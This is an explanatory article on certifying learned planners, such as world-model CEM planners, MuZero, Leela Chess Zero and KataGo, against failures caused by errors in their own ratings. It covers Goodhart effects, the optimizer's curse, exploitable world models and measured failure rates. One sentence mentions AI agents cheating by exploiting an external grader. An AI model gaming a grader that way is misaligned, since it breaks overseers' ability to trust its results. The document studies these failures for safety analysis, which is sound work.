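# Certifying learned planners against errors in their own ratings of actions

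## What is a learned planner, and what would it mean to certify one?

A learned planner chooses actions by searching for those that a learned model rates highest. The model is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience, and the search tries many possible actions on the model before the system carries out any of them. These planners steer simulated robots through mazes, push objects around tabletops, and play chess and Go. The term also covers networks that learn to do something equivalent internally, without a separate search program.

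The *rating* of an action or plan is the value (or cost) that the planner's own model predicts for it. Its *true value* is what it achieves when the system carries it out. No learned model is exact, so the two sometimes differ. A plan is *flawed* if the model rates it as good but it fails when executed. Certifying a learned planner means stating a bound on such failures and the conditions under which the bound holds.

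Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines a *policy* as a mapping from each state of the environment to probabilities over actions. A *value function* gives the total reward the system can expect if it starts in a given state and follows a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what follows from a sequence of actions. A policy yields an action directly, but a planner built on a world model also needs a search, because the model predicts only consequences.

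### One planner, step by step

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a planner that takes an image of the present situation and an image of the goal. A pretrained vision network turns each image into an array of numbers, called its latent state. A second network, the world model, predicts the next latent state from recent latent states and an action. In one test task, Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The world model for this task learned from 1,920 recordings, each 50 steps long, of the agent moving at random.

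To rate a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, the planner applies the world model $p$ repeatedly and measures how far the predicted end lies from the goal:

$$\hat z_t = p(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_0$ is the latent state of the present image and $z_g$ is that of the goal image. A low $C$ means the model predicts an end state that looks like the goal. The cost has no other terms, so it doesn't account for whether the prediction is reliable.

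The search is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran it on the released model with these settings:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Run each one through the world model and compute its cost $C$.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the distribution to those 30, and start again from step 1.

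The search rates 9,000 sequences over 30 rounds before the agent moves. The planner then returns the mean of the last distribution, which may not be one of the sequences it sampled. In many applications, the system carries out only the first few actions of this plan, takes a new image and searches again. This is called model predictive control.

Tian and colleagues also compute a true cost by applying the same formula to the image the simulator actually produces at the end of the plan. Comparing the true cost with the predicted cost is the basic measurement in this field, and it requires executing the plan.

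### Tree search, and planning without a search

CEM suits continuous actions such as forces and displacements. For games, where the actions are separate moves, the usual method is Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) used it in MuZero, a system that learned a model instead of being given the rules. The search builds a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the present position and, at every node, takes the move with the best combination of average value so far and a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives high probability and which have seldom been tried. At the edge of the tree, it applies the world model once, adds the new position, and gets an estimate of that position's value from the value function. It then uses the estimate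 to update the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, the system picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. The ratings depend on the policy, value function and world model, so an error in any of them can change which move is picked.

MuZero trains its policy network on the results of its search. It played Atari games well even with a single simulation, and so almost no lookahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had already absorbed the benefits of searching.

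Some networks go further and learn to plan with no search program at any stage. The best-studied case plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used rewards alone to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each move to the next, to play it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a close copy and fitted simple linear predictors, called probes, to its internal activity. The probes predicted where boxes would go up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing the activity changed the network's moves. The paper distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the best. It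 reports good evidence for a plan and, with low confidence, no evidence for a search.

The main follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), complicates that negative result by tracing how the network builds its plan. Individual channels of the internal state store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network's weights extend fragments of path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, spread negative activity back from obstacles, and let the stronger of two competing paths suppress the weaker. Erasing the stored contents of 37 of these path channels cut the share of levels solved by 41.3%, against 10.5% for the 37 channels outside the group. So the network does have rival candidates and a mechanism that ranks them. The paper likens the activations to a value function, though they do not reflect path length,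 which is odd because the training reward penalizes every step.

The newest work on Sokoban agents uses the same kind of probe. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent networks with two and four layers. The two-layer network starts with a less complete plan but continues planning while it acts, catches up over the next few moves and plays almost as well. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a network that runs the same layers repeatedly before each move and solves more levels than the older design with fewer parameters.

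The difference between explicit and internal planning affects what an auditor can record for certification. With a CEM planner, the auditor can log every candidate and its predicted cost. The Sokoban network has no explicit candidates or ratings to log, and what counts as either depends on how the auditor interprets the network's channels.

### Two sources of pressure

A model's errors matter most when there is pressure to find and exploit them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) observes that this pressure can come "exogenously from adversaries" or "endogenously from the optimizer itself".

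*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard formalisation of the outside adversary. When the environment is in state $s$, the adversary shows the agent a different state $\nu(s)$, chosen from a limited set $B(s)$ of neighbours of $s$. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. In the paper's example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position plans a route that would be sensible from that position and hits a wall. The adversary can also represent the worst case of ordinary sensor noise.

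Even with a perfect observation and no interference, the planner still compares thousands of plans and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Tian and colleagues point out that some plans have a low predicted cost because they are good and others only because the model errs in their favour, and the search cannot distinguish between them. They compare the result to an image made by optimising pixels until a classifier labels it a cat with near certainty, even though it is a mosaic of coloured blocks.

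*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the same idea into a definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

so that optimising on the model means preferring the worse policy. The definition concerns order only. It counts a reversal that costs almost nothing, and it leaves open how often a given planner would run into one.

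The two pressures differ in ways that matter for any guarantee. An outside adversary tries to cause failure by altering observations, within a budget $B(s)$ that the analyst fixes in advance. A planner's search alters actions, possibly choosing from everything the system can do. It selects for low predicted cost, so it reaches failures only where the model's errors lead it to them. The search is therefore weaker than a worst-case attacker because it does not seek out failures, but it is much less confined in what it can change.

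Most research on certification addresses outside adversaries. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) certifies the expected return of an agent whose observations are perturbed, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) has the same focus. Such results do not by themselves certify a planner against errors in its own ratings, because a planner that selects the same flawed plan for every observation in $B(s)$ is perfectly robust to such perturbations but still fails every time.

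### What a certificate contains

A certificate has four parts: a bound on failure, a scope, a level of confidence and a list of assumptions. In an invented example for the Wall task, at most 2% of the plans the planner selects will fail (the bound) when start and goal positions are drawn at random in a stated way (the scope). The method that produced this bound gives a false one in at most 5% of its uses (the confidence). The assumptions are that the test problems were drawn independently from the distribution the planner will meet in service, and that the model and search settings have not changed since the test. Many certificates also need an assumption about how rare, clustered or hard to reach the failures are.

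Formal verification proves properties of a system mathematically, replacing statistical confidence with proof but requiring stronger assumptions. Landers and Doryab put the typical claim in the form $x \in X \Rightarrow f(x) \in Y$: for every input in the set $X$, which may be infinite, the network's output lies in the acceptable set $Y$. If the proof is correct, there is no sampling error, but $X$, $Y$ and the mathematical description of the system may still not match reality. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe model checking, a central technique of the field, as an exhaustive exploration of all executions of a *model* of the program. A proof about what happens inside a learned planner's own world model is therefore subject to every error in that world model.

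Readers most easily overestimate a certificate by misjudging its scope. The narrowest scope is a single input. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* reviews one method with this scope. The method averages each action's predicted value over many noisy copies of one observation, then converts the gap between the best action and the runner-up into a radius within which no perturbation can change the choice. It guarantees only that the choice stays the same for that observation and others within the radius.

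A certificate with a wider scope covers a distribution of situations. It bounds the share of failures among situations drawn from that distribution, but guarantees nothing about any particular one. The bound applies only to the *reference distribution*, which is the collection of actions or situations on which someone measured the failure rate, before the planner's search reweights them. If an engineer checks the Wall model on random movements like those it learned from, the measured rate describes random movements. But the planner executes sequences that 30 rounds of selection have pushed towards a low predicted cost, and these may fail at a different rate.

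The widest scope is a whole episode in the world, from the first action to the last. Landers and Doryab note that an image classifier runs once per problem, whereas a policy has to run at every timestep, which makes verification much harder to scale. If each of 50 decisions carried an independent 1% chance of ruining the episode, about four episodes in ten would be ruined. Replanning can correct some errors. When Zhou and colleagues executed a single CEM plan on the Wall task without correction, 74% of attempts succeeded; when the planner searched again along the way, 96% did. But in Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so replanning after that mistake would not help. Extending a bound on single plans to whole episodes therefore requires a further premise about how mistakes accumulate and whether the system can recover from them.

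### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose one in every thousand randomly drawn plans is flawed. An engineer can estimate this rate among *ordinary candidates* by drawing plans at random and executing them.

The *exploitation rate* is the fraction of flawed plans among those the planner *selects*, and it can be far higher than the fraction among random candidates. In an extreme case, only 0.1% of random candidates are flawed, but the model rates them above all sound plans and the planner picks the best-rated of 1,000. The planner then selects a flawed plan whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Real searches are more complex and don't always go this badly, but Tian and colleagues found released planners whose selected plans failed more often than they succeeded.

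An *attacker's success rate* is the share of deliberate attempts to cause a failure that succeed. It depends on the attacker's skill, budget and access as well as on the system. The rate can be 100% even when failures are very rare in ordinary service, because the attacker may use inputs that would otherwise never occur. It can also be zero simply because the attack was weak. Manganaris and colleagues class falsification, the deliberate search for a violation, as good at finding bugs but unable to give a guarantee.

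Published figures do not always fit one of these definitions, so the denominator is worth checking. To calculate their "adversarial rate", Tian and colleagues take the problems that the plan from at least one round of the search solved, and report the fraction that the final plan fails. Because this rate leaves out problems that the search never solved, the overall share of final plans that fail is at least as large, and usually larger.

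## Why do the plans a planner rates highest so often fail, and how often do they?

The gap between the failure rate among ordinary candidates and the exploitation rate comes from selection. Take again the extreme case in which the model rates every flawed plan above every sound one, and let $p$ be the fraction of candidates that are flawed. A planner that draws $N$ candidates independently ends up with a sound plan only if all $N$ are sound, so the probability that it picks a flawed one is

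$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The CEM search on the Wall task rates 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in all. If one candidate in ten thousand is flawed, a search of that size picks a flawed plan about 59% of the time. With 1,000 candidates the figure would be about 10%, and with 100 it would be 1%.

### What the calculation leaves out

In a real model, flawed plans do not all sit at the top of the ratings. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive a more general formula for language models that sample $N$ answers and return the one a learned reward model scores highest. It carries over directly to plans. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank, so that $u = 0.99$ means that its rating beats 99% of the others, and let $q(u)$ be the share of flawed plans among candidates of that rank. Then

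$$\text{exploitation rate} = \int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank $u$ among $N$ draws. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of candidates nearly half the time. If the flawed plans are spread evenly over all ranks, the exploitation rate is $p$ for any $N$. If they fill the top ranks, the integral again equals $1-(1-p)^N$. Since the factor grows with $u$, no other arrangement of the same flawed plans gives a higher rate, so the simple calculation is the worst case for independent draws.

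But CEM doesn't draw plans independently. After the first round, it samples near the plans it rated highest in the previous round. If some of those are flawed, the next batch may contain a far larger share of flawed plans than $p$, so CEM can fail more often than the worst case for independent draws. It also returns the mean of its last distribution, which may fail even if every plan that went into the average would have worked. For example, the average of two good routes around an obstacle can run straight into it.

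The calculation also assumes that every problem has the same share of flawed candidates. The average would still be one in ten thousand if one problem in a hundred had 1% flawed candidates and the rest had none, but the planner would then fail on about 1% of problems instead of 59%.

Gui and colleagues also show that changing the true values of only the top-rated fraction $\delta$ of candidates can change the average result of a search over $N$ candidates by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ of the full range of values. A defect in the top hundred-thousandth of the ratings therefore has almost no effect on the average result of a search over 100 candidates, but can dominate the result of a search over a million. So an engineer who tests a planner only on small searches learns little about how it will perform on large ones.

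### Disappointment from ordinary noise

The highest-rated plan tends to fall short of its rating, even when the ratings are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three alternatives that are all worth zero. An analyst has an unbiased estimate of each, with independent errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that alternative expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that with 30 alternatives, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations. With 9,000, it would be about 3.8.

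The expected disappointment shrinks when the alternatives differ in true value, but by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The highest estimate still belongs to the best alternative 73% of the time.

So the optimizer's curse is mainly a problem for forecasts. If all the errors come from the same bell curve, the top-rated alternative is still the best choice available. The usual remedy pulls every estimate towards the average, which lowers the forecast for that alternative without changing the ranking. For certification, this means a planner's rating of its chosen plan is biased upward, even if its ratings of plans in general are unbiased.

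### When extreme ratings come from extreme errors

Whether more search keeps helping depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. The rating is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent and proves two results about candidates whose rating exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises.

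If large errors are rare enough (the condition is slightly stronger than requiring their probability to fall faster than any exponential) and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value of these candidates grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected true value returns to the average over all candidates, so the search does no better than picking a candidate at random.

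When rating errors are light-tailed, a huge error is so improbable that an extreme rating more likely comes from a good plan with a moderate error, whereas when they are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is a single huge error, which carries no information about the plan. Kwa and colleagues also show that penalizing departures from reference behaviour does not rule out this outcome in the heavy-tailed case.

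For plans that simply succeed or fail, $V$ has an upper limit, and the version of the result by Gui and colleagues fits better. Suppose 10% of candidates succeed, and success adds one point to the rating. As the number of candidates grows without limit:

| Independent error added to the rating | Success rate of the top-rated plan |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Rises towards 100% |
| Laplace, scale of one point | Rises to about 23% and stays there |
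| Heavy-tailed, such as Student-t | Returns to 10% |

A search may need many candidates to approach these limits. In simulations with mildly heavy-tailed errors (a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), Gui and colleagues saw no downturn with up to 512 candidates, although their theorem guarantees one in a large enough search.

In this model, even when errors are heavy-tailed, the top-rated plan is no worse than a random pick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a worse result in its own setting, where a measure and a goal can become negatively correlated as optimisation proceeds if the discrepancy between them follows a power law.

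A search can also do real damage with purely Gaussian errors, if the errors are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-rated correct answer and the best-rated wrong one. Correct answers have mean rating $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, success at first improves with more candidates and later collapses. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

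$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If correct answers rate two points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, then $d = 4$ and $n^\star$ is about 3,000 candidates, well below the 9,000 in the Wall search. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a longer search will do harm. In one simulated case where Gui and colleagues found such harm, the ratings had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

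A learned world model plausibly has such uneven errors. It learned from recorded experience, so it should be least accurate on unfamiliar actions, many of which fail. The direct measurements of tails, however, come from text. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two reward models and found distributions consistent with light tails, though one of the tests was ambiguous. Gui and colleagues examined public pools of answers covering several subjects and reward models, and found that harmful tails were rare and occurred only in code generation. These results are mildly reassuring about reward models, but they don't carry over to a world model's errors over sequences of actions.

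### Must an imperfect model contain exploitable errors?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) addresses a more basic question, which requires no assumption about error distributions. Exploitation, as defined earlier, is a reversed ranking of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$.

Its main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes at least one policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. If the environment and the model order the policies in such a set differently, and neither gives them all the same value, then the two must rank some pair of those policies in opposite ways.

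Two orderings can differ without a reversal if they differ only in their ties, as when the model gives equal value to two policies that the environment separates. The theorem excludes this harmless case. Its proof also shows that if the two orderings differ anywhere, every open neighbourhood contains a reversal. So restricting a planner to policies within some margin of the best one, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not remove the problem.

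The proof compares the direction in which a policy's value rises fastest in the environment with the direction in which it rises fastest in the model. These directions, or gradients, exist because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If they differ, some change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A small step along that change and a small step in reverse give two policies, one with the higher value in the environment and the other with the higher value in the model.

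The conclusion could fail only if the two directions coincided throughout the open subset. But for functions of this type, agreement on a small patch implies agreement on the whole space. The two orderings would then be identical everywhere, which contradicts the assumption.

The two policies in this construction can be almost the same, so the reversal may be tiny. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a particular search will end on the worse policy. It assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas an agent in the Wall task moves continuously.

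A finite list of policies leaves no room for small steps, so the argument no longer holds, but safety is still not guaranteed. Reward functions do have such a guarantee. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for nearly every finite set of policies, some imperfect but informative reward function never reverses the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the counterpart for world models is false, using a counterexample with three policies. One collects the reward at every step wherever it ends up, another never collects it, and the third collects it some of the time. Every possible world model ranks these three in the same order, so no model can differ from the truth in its ranking and still be safe.

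The counterexample involves no exploitation, and it does not prove that finite sets are dangerous. A very inaccurate model may still rank a finite list perfectly, while a fairly accurate one may reverse the order. The paper does not establish which general conditions determine the outcome.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also gives a condition that excludes large ones. It calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if $\pi$ scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher than $\pi'$ in the environment but more than $\varepsilon$ lower in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the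 two distributions.

The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is $(2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the horizon is $(2+200)/2 = 101$ steps, so a model with a hundredth of the error allows about nine times the horizon. The total reward over 11 steps cannot exceed 11, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the maximum.

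The formula follows from the simulation lemma, which limits how far any policy's value can differ between the model and the environment. A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ in both directions would require a difference larger than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of the two policies. The lemma therefore rules out the reversal whenever it rules out a difference that large.

The formula is exact in the worst case but overestimates the largest reversal in other cases. For two exploitable pairs of models with a horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem ruled out only reversals above about 8.8 and 8.5.

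The greater difficulty is that $\delta$ is a maximum over states and actions, so it can't be calculated from an average prediction error. If the prediction is entirely wrong for even one state and action, $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 shrinks to two steps. In a deterministic world, a model that predicts a single next state has $\delta = 1$ if it makes any error, because total variation counts a near miss as a complete miss. For the image-based planners discussed here, the formula therefore describes how errors accumulate but doesn't give a usable bound.

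### How often released planners lose solutions they had found

In November 2026, Tian and colleagues measured how often real searches end on flawed plans. They tested three released world models: DINO-WM, the source of the Wall example, and the similar LeWM and JEPA-WM. They planned with CEM and with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages candidate plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. They ran the search once per problem and, after every round, executed the current plan from the original starting position.

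On the 148 Wall problems, success with CEM rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept dropping throughout. The decline in success was much smaller on two tasks with LeWM. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, another navigation task, it fell from 80% to 77%.

Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from single rounds of the search on Wall. In round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost. By round 20 it was only 44%, so model error made up most of the predicted differences the search was selecting on.

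The best-of-$N$ calculation explains only part of this. It predicts that adding candidates does harm no matter how the search adds them. But when Tian and colleagues tripled the candidates per round and kept 30 rounds, success on Wall was 45%, not significantly different from the 39% before tripling. The damage seems to come more from repeated refitting than from the number of candidates.

They then applied the same test to thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The last column below, derived from the same results, gives the share of all final plans that fail (for MPPI, the share of mean plans).

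| Model, task and planner | Problems solved in some round | Of these, lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate | All final plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 61% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 63% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 40% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 37% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 36% |
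| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 29% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 18% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 23% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 14% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 33% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The adversarial rate leaves out problems that the search never solved, so it differs from the exploitation rate. For CEM on Wall, 64 of the 148 final plans replaced a working plan and failed, and another 26 failed on problems the search never solved. The exploitation rate is therefore between 43%, if the model rated none of those 26 plans as good, and 61%, if it rated all of them as good.

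On PushT, a task of pushing an object into place, JEPA-WM has an adversarial rate of only 6%, but a third of its final plans fail.

Cheating by AI agents is another kind of failure, because the agent exploits a grader outside itself and may accurately predict what its actions will do.

### Why the model does not notice

Tian and colleagues tested whether several warning scores could identify failing plans before execution, so that a planner could discard them. On problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, they measured how well each score separated failing plans from working ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Distance from the training data scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

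These scores fail because the search has already optimised the predicted end state they measure. Even for a flawed plan, the model predicts a realistic end state, as close to the training data as a real image in all but one case on Wall.

The actions themselves separate the plans slightly better. On Wall, the share of actions outside the range of the training data did so with a score of 0.63. Forcing all actions into that range raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, where only 3% of actions leave the range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%, because the flawed plans combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

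Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to an error in the released data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both movements, so it predicts only half the true change in position, and the search chooses actions that are too large as a result. Briefly retraining the model on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success to 82%.

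The most striking result, the collapse on Wall with DINO-WM, is largely the effect of one labelling error, so it isn't a typical figure for learned planners. The results for Reacher and Cube, which range from 16% to 47%, have no such explanation. The labelling error still matters to anyone writing a certificate, because the faulty model's validation loss, the standard check on its predictions, was normal and didn't reveal the problem.

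### A repair that is not a certificate

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose is a *round-trip check*. The world models predict one latent state for every block of five actions. A small extra network learns, from recorded data, to estimate the sum of the five actions from the states before and after them. It cannot recover the individual actions, because many different blocks lead from one state to the same next state. During the search, the network reads these sums back from the predicted states of each candidate. The planner adds the mismatch $r$ between these sums and the planned ones to the predicted cost $\hat c$:

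$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$$

A flawed plan often requires movements that its own predicted states do not support, so the penalty lowers its rank. With the check, CEM's success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. MPPI's success on Wall with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94%. The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

The gains are smaller when the planner can replan. With replanning, success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall. The gain on Wall was small because the released protocol stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, and because a second plan makes up for many first plans that fail. Benchmarks that report only success with replanning can therefore hide how often a single search goes wrong.

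None of this bounds the remaining failures. The check makes the planner choose a sound plan over a flawed one only if

$$\lambda\,[\,r(\text{flawed}) - r(\text{sound})\,] > \hat c(\text{sound}) - \hat c(\text{flawed})$$

so the flawed plan has to be more inconsistent with its own prediction, by a margin that outweighs the model's mistaken preference. A flawed plan whose actions match its wrong prediction passes. The extra network is also a learned model, and the search now optimises against it too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 rounds with the check in place, success on Wall fell from 76% to 65%. And on planners that seldom lost solutions, the check gave no significant gain and sometimes a lower score: 52% instead of 67% for JEPA-WM on PushT. An engineer still has to execute plans to find out whether a planner needs it.

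### Board games, where the true value is known

Chess endgames allow a much larger test, because computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces and stored the outcomes under perfect play in databases called tablebases. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns a policy and a value function by self-play and combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

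The six types of four-piece endgame tested contain about 20.6 million positions. The strong network's policy made 47,581 mistakes on its own and 714 with a search of 400 simulations. Search reduced a much weaker network's mistakes from about 2.1 million to 172,000. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made no mistakes. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) also reports that a 400-node search greatly reduced mistakes, both for Leela and for Stockfish, which uses a different kind of network and search.

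Search removed nearly all the errors in these endgames, whereas it added errors on Wall. One likely reason is that Leela searches with the actual rules of chess and learns only its policy and its evaluation of positions, so a deeper search reaches positions whose outcome is clear. Its search also averages the evaluations of many positions that could follow each move, which reduces the effect of any single error, while CEM concentrates on the candidates with the highest ratings.

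Even here, search sometimes makes play worse. In one position, Leela's policy favoured the winning move, but its value function rated a drawing move higher. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela chose the drawing move. From 2,700 simulations on, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela chose the winning move. Haque and colleagues conclude that a small search can hurt where the value function is badly wrong, but that a deep search overcame the problem in the cases they examined.

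Searching further ahead can lead to worse decisions, as researchers showed in the 1980s by constructing artificial games in which this happens. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts the explanation Dana Nau and colleagues gave in 2010, that the effect is strongest when each position offers many moves, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the evaluation distinguishes only a few levels. They found the effect in some chess endings and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

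Go endgames may be a modern case. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the strongest open-source Go program on puzzles that an exact solver can settle. On 22 of the original puzzles, the program's strong network found a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with a search of 100 visits. As they increased the search towards 102,400 visits, its success rate rose further and then declined. The set is small, and Husna and Müller suspect that chance decides some of the answers.

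In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits, but with a deeper search it switched to a losing move and concentrated its visits there. It rated winning and losing moves almost equally high throughout, so the extra search chose between them mostly on errors in the ratings. These failures arose without an opponent trying to cause them, unlike KataGo's losses to trained attackers.

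## What does it mean for failures to be sparse?

The claim that a planner's failures are sparse can mean at least four things. In the list below, an input is whatever the engineer tests, such as a plan, a starting situation or an image.

- Failures are *rare* if an input drawn from the reference distribution seldom fails.
- They are *distant* if most inputs from that distribution would have to change a lot before they failed.
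- They are *clustered* if a few small regions, or a few shared causes, account for most of them.
- They are *hard to reach* if the planner's own search seldom ends on one, so that the exploitation rate is low.

### Each claim can hold alone

Four invented planners show how these claims come apart.

Suppose a plan is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The flawed plans fill 10,000 square specks, each 0.00001 wide, arranged in an even grid. Together the specks cover a millionth of the area, so flawed plans are rare, but every plan is within about 0.007 of a speck. If the ratings rise towards each speck, a search that moves towards higher ratings ends in one.

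Suppose a warehouse robot makes short trips nine times in ten and otherwise travels to far corners of the building in every direction. Short trips always succeed, but half of the long ones fail, for many different reasons. Failures are distant from most plans, because a short trip would have to change a lot to become one. Yet they are common (5% of all trips) and have no shared cause, and if the model overrates long trips, it will direct the search toward them.

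A third planner's model represents one wet patch in the middle of the floor as dry. All failures happen there, so they form a single cluster. But 30% of plans cross the patch, most others would cross it after a slight change of course, and the search tends to select routes across it because they are shorter.

The last planner's model gives good ratings to many plans that fail, and these lie close to the sound plans and scattered among them. The planner never selects a failing plan, because the model always gives some sound plan a better rating and the search always finds that plan.

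Each planner satisfies one claim and violates the other three, so no claim implies another. Methods of certification differ in which claim they need:

| Method | What must be true of the failures for the method to help |
|---|---|
| Testing on random inputs | Nothing for a valid bound; rare for a low one |
| Sampling that concentrates on known kinds of failure | Clustered, or the method saves few tests |
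| Applying a bound from ordinary plans to selected plans | Hard for the planner's search to reach |
| Certifying an input against small perturbations | Distant from that input |
| Searching deliberately for failures | Easy for the tester's search to reach, if finding none is to be reassuring |
| Proving a property for every input in a set | Absent from the set, however improbable they are |
| Finding and repairing faults | Clustered around a few causes, or each repair removes little |

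### How close rare failures can be

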